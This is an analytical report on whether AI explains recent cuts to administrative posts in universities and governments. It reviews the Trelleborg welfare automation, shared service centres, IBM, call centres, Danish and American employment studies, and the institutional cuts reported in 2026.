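Computers took over the simpler parts of bookkeeping, leaving work that needed more expertise. Fewer people are qualified for such work, so it pays better, according to MIT's Sloan business school. Inventory clerks lost specialised tasks instead. More people could do the remaining work, so pay fell and employers hired many more clerks.

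The number of accounting clerk jobs fell by 32% over 38 years, or about 1% a year. Employers could make cuts at that pace without large rounds of redundancies, simply by not replacing some of the clerks who retire.

AI could change a university enquiries officer's job in two ways. If a chatbot answers questions about deadlines and the officer deals with visa problems and bereavements, the job requires more expertise, and the university needs fewer people to do it. If AI interprets the regulations and the officer only copies the answer into an email, almost anyone could do the job. Ant Bagshaw thinks AI can already automate some interpretation of university statutes, so the second outcome is possible too.

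Universities and ministries would probably not see the job growth that inventory clerks did because, unlike firms, they gain little income from handling more work. Public employers also pay by grade, so a change in the expertise a job needs may appear as regrading rather than as a rise or fall in wages. Accounting clerks are therefore the more useful comparison for people worried about the number of posts.

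### Automated welfare decisions in Trelleborg

Trelleborg, a Swedish town of about 45,000 people, is the closest public-sector example, because software there makes some decisions by itself. The town pays social assistance to people whose other income does not cover their needs, and residents have been able to apply online since 2015. In early 2017 the town added robotic process automation, software that follows fixed rules and copies data between systems as a clerk would. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen (2022) studied the system in *Digital Discretion*, using internal reports and interviews with politicians, managers and caseworkers.

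A caseworker meets every first-time applicant. After that, people have to reapply every month, and the software compares their income and expenses with the previous month's and checks them against data from seven agencies. The software decides the case if little has changed and passes it to a caseworker if a lot has. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that investigates automated decisions, reports in *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation* that decisions that could take two days now take less than a minute.

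According to the town's reports, the software does at least part of the work on 85% of online applications and all of the work on 30%. In 2017, 75% of applications came in online. If the 30% and 75% figures held at the same time, the software completed between a fifth and a quarter of all applications. Managers said refusals were much harder to program than approvals because the town must explain its reasons. Caseworkers therefore still handle complicated refusals and appeals.

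The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, says the town cut its caseworkers from 11 to three, a figure it credits to an earlier AlgorithmWatch publication. That 73% cut is far larger than the share of applications that the software completes alone. Partial automation could explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that the town stopped asking every applicant for proof of income and expenses and began checking about one application in ten, a change that would also have saved a lot of time with paper forms. In May 2019 the town resumed requiring some documents with new applications.

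The 11 caseworkers did not necessarily lose their jobs. A town official told AlgorithmWatch that the main aim was to move staff from handling documents to meeting people. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen found that many caseworkers could now concentrate on helping applicants find work, and that staff had more time for difficult cases. If eight caseworkers moved to such jobs, the benefits desk lost eight posts, but the town's total staff may not have changed. Some caseworkers resisted the reorganisation early on.

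The town's spending on social assistance also fell, but that money goes to residents rather than to staff. The town reported that more people became self-supporting in the same period, and Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen did not measure how much of the drop in costs came from cheaper administration.

Other Swedish towns had more trouble. When Kungsbacka introduced the Trelleborg model in 2018, 12 of its 16 social workers resigned in protest, and most never came back. They doubted that automated decisions were legal, and feared that moving benefits from social services to the employment department would cause staff to miss problems affecting, for example, a child's welfare. By early 2020 the town had still not fully automated its decisions. Someone looking only at its staff numbers could have wrongly concluded that software had replaced three-quarters of the team.

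In *Digital automatisering i kommunal socialtjänst*, Svensson (2023) followed five municipalities that had used similar systems for one to five years. After interviews in 2020 and 2022, she doubted that they had become as efficient as they wanted, because the technology took up so many resources. Trelleborg is therefore probably one of the more successful cases, and it also had several years to simplify the process before automating it.

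Much university work resembles processing monthly reapplications for a benefit. A student who renews a hardship grant or asks for another extension sends in the same few facts each time, and staff decide most requests by applying a rule. Answering free-text emails is less similar, because Trelleborg's software could not interpret them. Language models can interpret them, but they follow rules less predictably. Automation also saves less time where an official must approve every case, and at the time nearly everyone except Trelleborg and its lawyers thought Swedish law barred municipalities from leaving decisions to software.

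### Shared service centres

Trelleborg could move work easily because one small town ran the whole service. A large university has to bring staff together first, often in a shared service centre, which handles functions such as payroll, finance and human resources for many departments or several institutions. In the recruitment example, bringing staff together turns eight part-empty weeks into a spare post.

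The University of Michigan and the University of California, Berkeley, both moved administrative work from departments into a shared centre in the 2010s, before language models could do any of it. Michigan first expected to save about $17 million a year, then lowered its estimate sharply before the centre opened. Academics there objected to losing staff who knew their departments. Berkeley opened its centre as part of a wider programme meant to save $75 million a year, and later replaced it with regional teams that each serve a group of departments.

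These figures are forecasts and targets, so they are weak evidence of how many posts a centre removes. To find out, a university would have to count administrators in both the centre and the departments, before and after the centre is set up. A department that loses its administrator to the centre may hire a "coordinator" a year later to deal with the centre, and counting only the centre's staff would leave out that post.

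Verhamme and Britton say that British universities constantly discuss sharing services with one another but rarely do so on a large scale. Local authorities already share legal services and internal audit, and National Health Service trusts collaborate on payroll. One obstacle for universities is that they have to charge each other VAT on services that would be free of it if each university did the work itself. At the standard rate of 20%, a shared centre has to do the work for about 17% less to match the in-house cost. That would cancel nearly all of the 18% saving in the recruitment example. The VAT does not apply when a university pools its own departments.

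Pooling can also create management posts. If the university in the example puts its seven remaining recruiters under a new team leader, it employs eight people again, and the team leader probably costs more than the administrator who left. Verhamme and Britton found that centralisation often adds management layers.

### What restructuring and outsourcing cost

Verhamme and Britton argue that cutting posts can be expensive. Universities routinely hire consultancies to lead a restructuring and bring in change managers, while existing staff get less done because they are worried about their jobs. Universities also cut training to save money, then have to buy the missing skills from outside at a higher price. *Times Higher Education* summarised the argument in the headline *Restructuring ‘too often adding cost rather than removing it’* (2026).

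Outsourcing after redundancies brings further costs. Several senior managers told Verhamme and Britton that universities underestimate the work of managing a contractor, and that fixing problems mid-contract can cost more than the university originally saved. The risk is greater when the quality of a service is hard to define in a contract. A university can see whether a contractor has cleaned a lecture theatre, but it is much harder to specify good advice to a distressed student. The same difficulty would arise if a university paid the supplier of an AI enquiries service by the number of enquiries closed.

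The study supports these claims mainly with the accounts of managers and staff. It draws on surveys with 450 respondents, interviews with senior leaders and 50 annual reports, but does not compare the full cost of a service before and after outsourcing, so it shows how savings can disappear but not how often. In the foreword, two consultants from the firm that commissioned the research say the sector has "almost no measurement" of whether restructuring, centralisation and outsourcing achieved their aims, a gap that weakens the case against restructuring as much as the case for it.

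Staff numbers do show which posts universities cut and which they added. The study gives these headcounts for the UK:

| Occupation | 2019/20 | 2023/24 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative and secretarial | 62,375 | 63,895 | +2% |
| Associate professional | 44,385 | 45,960 | +4% |
| Professional | 43,450 | 53,710 | +24% |
| Managers and directors | 9,020 | 10,960 | +22% |
| Cleaning and portering | 21,720 | 18,385 | −15% |
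| Housekeeping and catering | 12,085 | 10,640 | −12% |

Universities outsourced much of the cleaning and catering, so many of those jobs continued with another employer. The number of administrative posts did not fall, although universities had been buying new digital systems. Verhamme and Britton argue that this happened because universities paid for the systems but not for the training and redesign needed to make them work. Universities then had to pay both the administrators whom the systems should have replaced and specialists to run the systems.

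Growing regulation is another possible reason, since it has added to the work, according to the study. Without it, the number of administrative staff might have fallen. The figures also end in 2023/24, before universities announced more than 12,000 job cuts in the year to July 2026 and before most of them had much experience with AI. They are good evidence that buying ordinary software did not quickly remove administrative posts, but weaker evidence about how AI agents will affect those posts.

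TechnologyOne, which sells administrative software to universities, paid for the study. A software company would welcome the conclusion that universities should spend more on making systems work, but it has less reason to publicise that universities rarely get the promised savings.

Redundancies can also prevent the savings meant to justify them. One survey respondent said their university had many broken processes and could free up capacity by fixing them, but had made the people who do that work redundant. In the recruitment example, somebody has to set up the AI tool, write the rules for checking and persuade eight departments to share their vacancies. If that person leaves in the first round of cuts, each vacancy may still take 10 hours, with fewer people to do the work.

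### Human resources at IBM

In May 2023 Arvind Krishna, chief executive of IBM, which had engineers and scale that most universities lack, told Bloomberg that about 26,000 of the company's employees worked in back-office jobs such as human resources. He said AI and automation could easily replace 30% of them (about 7,800) within five years. IBM planned to slow or pause hiring for these roles, so much of the reduction would come from not replacing people who left.

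Two years later, Krishna told the Wall Street Journal that AI agents had taken over the work of a couple of hundred human resources employees. He said IBM's total employment had risen because the company had spent the savings on hiring programmers and salespeople. Two hundred is less than 3% of 7,800, but the comparison is rough because it leaves out other back-office functions and the last three of the five years.

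Human resources work at IBM is very similar to a university's, because employees at both ask about leave, need letters confirming their employment and move between departments. IBM's experience is therefore good evidence that software can remove clerical posts in human resources while the employer as a whole grows. But the figures come from the head of IBM, who has a reason to describe the software as a success because the company sells this kind of product.

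A university would have trouble copying IBM's result. IBM has hundreds of thousands of employees who use common systems, so automating one type of request can save thousands of hours. A university with 5,000 staff receives far fewer requests, and these often involve different contracts for academics, technicians and hourly-paid tutors. It could still spend its savings on other staff, as Louisiana State University says it will by hiring academics, but an employer's growth helps a clerk who has lost their post only if there is a suitable vacancy.

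### Call centres

Call centre work is the most similar to handling a shared enquiries mailbox. Call centres already pool their staff and time every call, so saving a minute per call should quickly reduce the number of people they need.

*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount fell year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after no such falls in the previous 62 quarters since 2009, and the latest fall was the steepest.

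The decline in call centre employment began in high-income countries, but the worldwide total also fell, so companies did not only move the work to cheaper countries. Revelio Labs also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. Employment in both grew together until ChatGPT launched in late 2022. It then stalled or declined in call centres but kept growing in other white-collar work. A general economic slump would probably have affected both, so the comparison strengthens the case that AI is a cause. It cannot rule out causes specific to call centres, such as customers using apps instead of phoning.

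The Straits Times economics column *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) cites a study in which an AI assistant helped customer support workers resolve 15% more problems an hour. If every call centre achieved that gain and the number of problems stayed the same, call centres would need about 13% fewer people. The actual fall is less than half of that. Many centres may not use such tools well yet, or cheaper support may have led companies to offer more of it.

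Jobs can grow despite AI, as they have in the Philippines, one of the industry's main centres. Contact centre and business process firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, according to their industry association. That figure includes workers outside telephone support, in areas such as accounting and healthcare administration. The worldwide data, by contrast, run into 2026. A country can also gain jobs while the world loses them if foreign companies send it a larger share of their work.

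Total employment also cannot show how many people the Philippine firms would have hired without AI. The wider outsourcing industry had aimed to employ 2.5 million people by 2028, but has lowered its best-case target to 2.14 million. The old target may have been too ambitious, so the cut is not clear evidence of displacement. According to The Straits Times, the old target required growth of 9.6% a year. The new one requires about 4%, close to the 3.7% the industry achieved in 2025. American proposals to discourage companies from sending call centre work abroad could also reduce hiring.

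A steep fall in employment is also hard to interpret. Jamaica's outsourcing sector lost a third of its jobs in two years, leaving about 40,000. The new head of its industry association blamed low productivity, a shortage of workers and Hurricane Melissa, which struck in October 2025 (Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026)). The association has an interest in reassuring clients and recruits, but a hurricane could plausibly cause a sudden loss of work. AI's effect is similarly hard to separate from other causes in the payroll data since 2022.

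Call centre work closely resembles handling routine university enquiries, but the employers are very different. A call centre company that becomes faster can take on another client, which may be how the Philippine firms kept growing, but a university admissions office cannot take over another university's enquiries. The admissions office also has a smaller team, lower turnover and usually stronger unions, so it would probably cut posts more slowly. However, if the number of enquiries stays the same and the university has no other work for its staff, it is less likely than a call centre company to keep them all.

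## What employment records since 2022 show, and whether AI explains the cuts

Economists have also looked for AI's effect in national employment records. The most detailed studies, from Denmark and the United States, did not find large overall job losses. In the American records, however, employment of people in their early twenties has fallen in the jobs AI can do best.

### Danish workplaces with and without chatbots

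Most employment studies identify which jobs AI could affect but not which employers use it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, worked with Denmark's national statistics office to identify both. In late 2024 they asked 115,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including office clerks, human resources staff and customer support specialists, whether they used AI chatbots and what their employer's policy on them was. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces replied. Humlum and Vestergaard then matched the answers with official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

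The study compared chatbot adopters with non-adopters before and after November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. If hours grew by 3% both at workplaces that encourage chatbots and at those that do not, chatbots made no measurable difference, whatever the economy was doing. The method also accounts for lasting differences between the groups. For example, workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed.

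Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots changed no differently from hours elsewhere. The estimates rule out effects larger than 2% on those hours and on the earnings of chatbot users. People who had worked at these workplaces before chatbots arrived kept their hours, and employers created and closed jobs at the usual rate. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect, although the estimates for a single occupation, such as office clerks, are much less precise.

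The Danish findings are good evidence against rapid displacement. Danish employers can hire and dismiss people cheaply, so they could have cut staff, and 43% of them actively encouraged chatbot use. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in their job, which fits the prediction that AI will change jobs without removing them.

Chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users. Many moved into IT support and, to a lesser extent, office work, perhaps because a chatbot can fill gaps in a newcomer's knowledge. This could help clerks who lose their jobs find other work, but it could also increase competition for the remaining clerical jobs.

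The study is less reassuring about 2026 because its records end almost two years before capable agents arrived. It would also fail to detect an effect of just under 2%, which is nearly 10 posts in a university with 500 administrators. The comparison also misses anything that affects adopters and non-adopters alike. If a university that had not adopted chatbots froze recruitment because it expected AI to take over the work later, its lost posts would make the adopters look better. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such anticipation would push their estimates towards zero.

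### Young workers on American payrolls

The American records run 18 months longer. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data up to June 2026 from the payroll company ADP. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, without knowing which employers used AI.

Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026. It rose by about 4% in the group of jobs most exposed to AI, so there was no widespread displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups. This shortfall was 15% in the data to July 2025. Older workers in exposed jobs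 had no comparable shortfall.

The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI. Young people already in those jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. A university could also hire fewer young people by not readvertising junior posts. The change would be easy to overlook because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample.

Among jobs that are hard to do from home, young people's employment also grew more slowly where exposure to AI was higher. The more exposed jobs in this group include office clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists. In occupations with few graduates, a gap between more and less exposed jobs also appears among workers up to the age of 30. Experience may therefore protect clerks less than it protects professionals.

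Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against reading their figures as the effect of AI, for several reasons:

- Exposed occupations were already on a different path before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in them boomed during the pandemic and then fell back. By November 2022 it had returned to roughly its 2018–19 position relative to the least exposed jobs, so the later fall is more than a correction, but something other than AI was clearly affecting these jobs.
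- The estimate shrinks when they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates. In their main regression, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs falls from 18 percentage points to nine. A worse market for graduates in general could explain the difference. So could AI itself, if it is best at the kind of knowledge that people learn in formal education.
- The gap is much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024 it was about 13 percentage points in the ADP sample and two in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than the typical American employer and have more staff in exposed jobs.

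Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Leaving out technology firms or allowing for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates barely changed the result, which also held under two measures of remote work. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

### Why the two studies can both be right

Early-career workers' share of employment also fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark. But Humlum and Vestergaard found that workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not cut young workers more than other workplaces had. Across the Danish occupations, the early-career share fell by about 0.6 percentage points. On their estimates, employers' encouragement of chatbots could account for at most 0.14 points of that fall, or less than a quarter.

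Something else must therefore explain most of the Danish fall up to the end of 2024. Possible explanations include the state of the economy and employers holding back because they expect AI to have an effect. The Danish data cannot explain why the American gap kept widening in 2025 and 2026.

Earlier recessions give another reason for caution. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) examines the private industries that are now most exposed to AI. In the recent period, young people's employment in these industries fell by about 16% relative to older workers and to other industries. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI was available, the equivalent falls were about 15% and 18%. However, the exposed industries also shed older workers in those recessions, while this time they apparently did not. A weak job market for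 beginners can produce such a fall without AI, but AI could still have contributed to the latest one.

American studies of individual employers have produced conflicting results. Meng and Chen cite work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger that found slower hiring of junior staff in firms that had adopted generative AI. They also cite a study that associates Copilot with more hiring of entry-level software engineers. Part of the problem is identifying which firms have adopted AI. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger inferred adoption from job adverts that mention AI skills. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers directly, because they doubt that adverts capture the use of ordinary chatbots, which need no specialist.

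### How much job loss a null result leaves open

Several American studies of whole occupations have produced null results, meaning estimates that are statistically indistinguishable from zero. A null result rules out only effects large enough for the data to detect, so it does not prove that AI has eliminated no jobs, although people often read it that way.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, calculated how large a fall in employment these studies could have detected. American workers report that generative AI saves them 1.4% to 2.2% of their working hours. If employers had cut jobs to match all the hours saved, employment would be only about 2% lower. Surveys that count jobs by occupation are too imprecise to rule out a fall of that size.

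Workers spent 4% to 6% of their hours using AI and saved roughly 0.36 hours for each hour of use. If all the saved time became job losses, an occupation's employment would fall by about 0.36% for every 1% of its working hours spent using AI. Meng and Chen re-estimated a comparison by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, and found that the data are compatible with a fall of up to 0.39%. This is larger than 0.36%, so the null result does not rule out the case in which all the saved time became job losses. The same was true of a second comparison, where the data are compatible with a fall of up to 0.45% and the fall in that case would be 0.35%.

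The same data are compatible with no job losses. The margin in the first comparison is narrow and depends on assumptions that Meng and Chen state, including that people use AI in proportion to their occupation's exposure score and that employers in every occupation respond in the same way. They also chose some details of the method after seeing the results.

The Danish study is more precise, but not precise enough to settle this point. If workplaces that encourage chatbots saved 2% more of their hours than other workplaces and cut staff to match, the job loss would be about the smallest that Humlum and Vestergaard could detect.

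Such an effect would be almost impossible to detect in a single institution's staff numbers. In a university with 300 administrators, a 2% saving equals six posts. At the turnover rates reported for Leeds, between 15 and 24 administrators would leave each year anyway. The university could leave six of those posts empty, and its staff numbers would not show the reason.

The small amount of time AI saves also limits how much of the job cuts it can explain. An institution that cuts 10% of its administrators can't have covered the loss with tools that save 2% of their time. Either its tools save far more time than average, or it is cutting jobs because it expects larger savings later, or most of the cut has another cause.

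### Routine and expert jobs in US federal agencies

Unlike the evidence above, which is not specific to government, *AI adoption in bureaucracies* (Pieroni and Rossello Roig, 2026) covers US federal agencies from early 2019 to late 2024. It gives each occupation a fixed score for AI exposure and averages the scores across each agency's workforce every quarter. When an agency's average rose by one standard deviation, the share of its staff in routine jobs (administrative, clerical and blue-collar) fell by about 1.4 percentage points, and the share in professional and technical jobs rose by 1.5 points.

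Pieroni and Rossello Roig conclude that the pattern suggests reallocation rather than displacement. This is a plausible description of how governments change, since civil service rules make it hard to dismiss people or alter their pay. But the scores for each occupation are fixed, so an agency's average score can rise only when its mix of staff changes, for instance when it recruits analysts as warehouse workers retire. The study therefore relates one change in the mix of staff to another. It has no data on whether an agency used AI, and Pieroni and Rossello Roig say it cannot identify AI's effects.

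The share of routine jobs can also fall without any being cut. If an agency with 400 routine staff and 600 others hires 100 more experts, its routine share drops from 40% to 36% even though no clerk has left. About two-thirds of the study period also came before ChatGPT. Like the long decline of junior grades in the British civil service, the study is better evidence that governments were already moving away from routine jobs than that AI is now speeding up the move.

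### American colleges in 2025

The most recent figures for American higher education come from CUPA-HR, the professional association for college human resources staff. In 2025, the number of full-time staff fell by 6.6% and part-time staff by 23.9%, while the number of tenured and tenure-track academics rose by 7% (Unglesbee (2026), in *Colleges made deep staff cuts while adding tenure-track faculty last year*).

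The 6.6% fall in 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, may have been largely a correction after rapid hiring rather than a sign of displacement by AI. Full-time staff numbers had risen by 6.5% the year before, the largest increase in a decade, according to CUPA-HR's *Changes in Workforce Size*. Together, the two changes leave colleges with about 99.5 full-time staff for every 100 they had in 2023 (1.065 × 0.934 = 0.995).

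About 1,000 institutions volunteered for the survey, and CUPA-HR advises against generalising from them to such a varied sector. Marcus reports that the association also says staff numbers have often recovered after past falls and that it may be too early to call this a trend. The figures also count all staff, from counsellors to groundskeepers.

An older CUPA-HR report covers clerical work more directly, since it counts "non-exempt" staff, those entitled to overtime pay under American law. They include many office assistants, as well as cleaners and maintenance workers. The number of full-time staff in this group fell by 9% between 2017 and the 2023–24 academic year (CUPA-HR's *The Non-Exempt Staff Workforce in Colleges and Universities Is Shrinking* (2025)). Most of that period came before AI chatbots, so a further decline after 2024 would be evidence about AI only if it were faster than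 the earlier one.

The 6.6% fall here also looks too large for AI alone to explain. If college staff saved the same share of their hours as other American workers, at most 2.2%, AI could account for no more than a third of the fall.

Universities were short of money. The AAUP, which represents American academics, reports that state funding per student fell by 2.9% after inflation in the 2025 fiscal year, partly because enrolment at public institutions rose by about 4.5%. Other institutions lost students they depended on. Quinn (2026) reports in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* that master's enrolment in science, engineering and health fell by 5% between 2024 and 2025. The Trump administration also disrupted federal research funding.

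Falling enrolment and falling funding affect administrative work differently. A college that loses students has fewer applications and enquiries to handle, so it can cut some posts without new technology. A public university with more students and less money for each has more work and fewer staff to do it. If its service held up, something must have reduced the staff time per case, possibly AI, but the university may instead have done less and let queues grow. Headcount alone does not show which of these happened.

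Kevin McClure, a professor of higher education quoted by Marcus, says staff posts go first because tenure and student demand for particular subjects make academics harder to cut. But a lack of money can't be the only reason for the cuts if colleges were adding tenure-track academics at the same time. Some were probably choosing to spend less on administration and more on teaching and research, as Louisiana State said it would in 2026.

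### The reasons universities gave in 2026

American universities continued to cut staff in 2026. The table gives the reported reasons or financial circumstances for some of the cuts announced that September and October. The details come from *Some Campuses Announced Massive Personnel Cuts in September* (Moody, 2026), *Personnel Cuts Impact Both Public and Private Campuses* (Moody, 2026) and, for Utah, *University of Utah to lay off hundreds of staffers* (Cabrera, 2026).

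| University | Posts to go | Reported reasons or circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | 285 to 855 staff | Costs rising faster than income, pressure from the state, less federal research money, fewer young people from 2032 |
| Oregon | More than 100, about a third of them vacant | Budget gap of $65 million, fewer students from other states |
| Commonwealth University of Pennsylvania | Up to 100 staff and 75 academics | Deficit of $17 million |
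| Tulsa | 9% of staff, mostly in central administration | More than $90 million of short-term debt, lower credit rating |
| Seton Hall | 46 administrative posts | Cost-cutting programme |
| Southern California (engineering school) | 65 | Budget cuts |

The University of Maine was also preparing lay-offs to close a projected $19 million shortfall (Unglesbee, 2026, *University of Maine preparing for staff and faculty layoffs*).

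All of these reasons concern money or student numbers. An institution's explanation is only moderately good evidence, because some managers may blame AI for cuts it didn't cause, and others may leave AI out for fear of a dispute with staff. But deficits and credit downgrades are hard to invent, and the sums at Oregon, Pennsylvania and Tulsa are large enough to explain the cuts without AI.

AI is a more plausible contributor at Utah. The university describes itself as financially strong, and Higher Ed Dive puts its estimated operating margin for fiscal 2027 at 5.3%. The cuts fall on human resources, finance, IT, marketing, fundraising and administrative support, where much of the work is the kind AI can do. Utah calls the programme a "modernization effort" and expects to consolidate, simplify or eliminate work.

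None of that requires AI. Utah had already centralised its fundraising support staff and combined several colleges, and further mergers could remove posts in the same way. The top of its range is three times the bottom, which suggests that nobody has worked out how much work will disappear. Under a separate plan, the University of Utah is putting $4.94 million into AI and turning about 100 administrative posts into posts that support students. Counting only administrative posts would make those 100 look like cuts.

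### Britain and Canada

British records are published too slowly to show what has happened to university administrators since AI tools became common. The national breakdown by occupation that Verhamme and Britton used ends in 2023/24. Newer totals are available for Wales, where Medr, the body that oversees Welsh universities, counted 21,995 staff in 2024/25, down 2.8% from the year before and the first fall since 2020/21. This total includes academics, so it shows that the workforce shrank but not which kinds of jobs were lost.

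In Whitehall, the official reason for current cuts is the government's targets for running costs. The fall in staff numbers in the two most junior grades is not clear evidence of AI's effect either. Numbers fell by about 4% in the year to 2025, the same as the average annual fall since 2010. But that average includes the large cuts before 2016, so the latest fall could still be faster than those in the years just before ChatGPT.

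Canada publishes much more detail. Its government wants to reduce the federal public service from close to 368,000 people in 2023–24 to 330,000, which it describes as more sustainable. Most of the current cuts come from a review of spending. By 14 October 2026, departments had identified 17,977 posts below executive level and 832 executive posts to eliminate, according to the Government of Canada's *Workforce reductions in the federal public service* (2026).

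Only 9,643 of the 17,977 posts were held by someone who faced a formal process for losing the job. The other 8,334 (46%) were already vacant or due to go through attrition and similar means, so counting only lay-offs would miss nearly half of the reduction.

The Canadian figures also allow a rough check on whether AI explains the cuts. If software were taking over form-processing, departments that process many forms should lose a larger share of their posts than other departments.

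| Department | Staff | Non-executive posts to go | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment and Social Development | 42,520 | 5,313 | 12.5% |
| Natural Resources | 6,044 | 785 | 13.0% |
| Health | 9,628 | 1,056 | 11.0% |
| Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship | 11,148 | 324 | 2.9% |
| All departments listed | 231,801 | 17,977 | 7.8% |

Employment and Social Development, which administers benefits, and the immigration department handle the most applications from the public. The first is losing 12.5% of its posts and the second 2.9%. Natural Resources, which has a much smaller role in processing claims, is losing slightly more than 12.5%. This pattern fits a spending review better than automation. The comparison is only a rough check, because the immigration department may have made its cuts earlier or have a growing caseload, and because each department could still use AI to decide which of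 its own posts to remove.

### Separating AI from enrolment and funding

Comparing institutions under similar financial pressure, some with AI and some without, could isolate AI's effect. Comparing offices within each institution as well would work better, because a deficit affects every office while an enquiries chatbot mainly affects the enquiries team.

The invented figures below are for 20 universities that introduce such a chatbot and 20 others with similar changes in enrolment and income.

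| | Posts before | Posts two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiries teams, with chatbot | 500 | 430 | −14% |
| Enquiries teams, without chatbot | 500 | 465 | −7% |
| Other administrators, universities with chatbot | 5,000 | 4,700 | −6% |
| Other administrators, universities without chatbot | 5,000 | 4,700 | −6% |

Enquiries teams with a chatbot shrank by 14%, while those without one shrank by 7%, so the chatbot accounts for about seven percentage points of the cut, or 35 posts. The last two rows make this estimate more convincing because they show that the universities with chatbots were not cutting harder everywhere.

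Comparing universities that buy a chatbot with those that don't can still mislead, because the ones in the most financial trouble may buy first. A researcher should therefore check that employment was following the same trend in both groups before the purchase. The count also has to include vacancies and contractors, and follow staff who move to another office. An institution could avoid most of these problems by choosing at random which departments get the tool first.

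Humlum and Vestergaard have made the central part of this comparison. They know which workplaces encouraged AI use, and the occupations they studied include office clerks and human resources staff. But they grouped their main results by occupation across the whole economy, without separating out universities or government offices. Their records also stop in 2024. The American payroll study, the federal agency study and the CUPA-HR survey have newer data but no information on which employers use AI. None of these sources can therefore show whether AI caused the university and government cuts of 2025 and 2026.

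For a single round of cuts, where no such comparison is possible, some simpler checks can make AI a more or less likely cause:

- Timing: the tool was handling real cases before the employer decided how many posts to remove, unlike at Britain's Department for Business and Trade.
- Location: the posts went from the offices that use the tool, and offices without it lost fewer.
- Size: the hours the tool saves, after checking, are roughly equal to the hours the employer removed.
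- Service: the remaining staff handle as many cases as before, without longer queues or unpaid overtime.

The full comparison will become harder to make as fewer offices go without AI. Only about 6% of the Danish employers prohibited chatbots in late 2024. Once nearly every office uses some form of AI, researchers will have to compare offices that adopted a particular agent early with those that adopted it late, which they can do only if institutions record when each system started doing the work.

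## Whether cheaper administration brings in more work

An office that needs less time per case can keep all its posts if enough extra cases arrive. The staffing identity shows how many it takes. The office needs V₀ × t₀ / H posts before it adopts AI and V₁ × t₁ / H afterwards. These are equal when V₁ / V₀ = t₀ / t₁, so the number of posts stays the same if volume grows by

t₀ / t₁ − 1

In the recruitment service with eight posts, AI cut the time per vacancy from 10 hours to 8.2. If the university then filled 22% more vacancies (10 / 8.2 − 1 = 0.22), or about 1,463 a year instead of 1,200, the service would need all eight people again.

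| Fall in staff time per case | Growth in cases that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 18% | 22% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

The AI office assistants in the trials saved 3% to 6% of the working day, and a slight increase in work could fill the time saved. If an agent did 90% of the work, however, the office would need ten times as many cases to keep all its staff.

Faster replies may bring in more requests, but most of the evidence on request volume is about people using AI to write applications, complaints and appeals. Their use of AI adds work even in offices that don't use it themselves.

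### Surges in requests to government

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, use the term "agentic flooding" for an AI-caused surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains a public service. They expect such surges because the effort of dealing with government deters many people who could claim or complain. When Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, for example, reports rose by 33% even without chatbots.

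To find cases, the researchers had language models name 2,288 candidate services in 12 countries and search for evidence on each. A case entered the dataset only if AI could plausibly make the service easier to use, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source had linked the change to AI. A human reviewer checked each case before including it. Only 84 cases, from 11 jurisdictions, met all the conditions. Nineteen concern courts and legal services, ten complaints to regulators, and nine benefits.

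In 87% of the cases, people used language models to produce text with little effort and did the rest of the process by hand. Requests became more complex in 76 cases, more numerous in 50, and both in 42. More requests raise V, while more complex ones raise t and so reduce the time saving. If AI-written material made each vacancy in the recruitment service 10% slower to fill, the 8.2 hours would become about nine, and 11% more vacancies would then be enough to cancel the saving.

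Schmitz and colleagues say their data cannot prove that AI caused the surges or measure its contribution. They looked only for positive ones, and just 25 of the 84 cases have figures over time. Some of those figures start rising before ChatGPT's release. The dataset probably also misses cases, because officials can recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter but not in a short online form.

Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many separate bodies to have made the same mistake. This is reasonable, but the bodies may not have reached their judgments independently. Officials in different countries read similar news about AI, and those in overstretched offices have a reason to blame an outside cause. Schmitz and colleagues describe the effects so far as moderate.

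### Urgent applications in German courts

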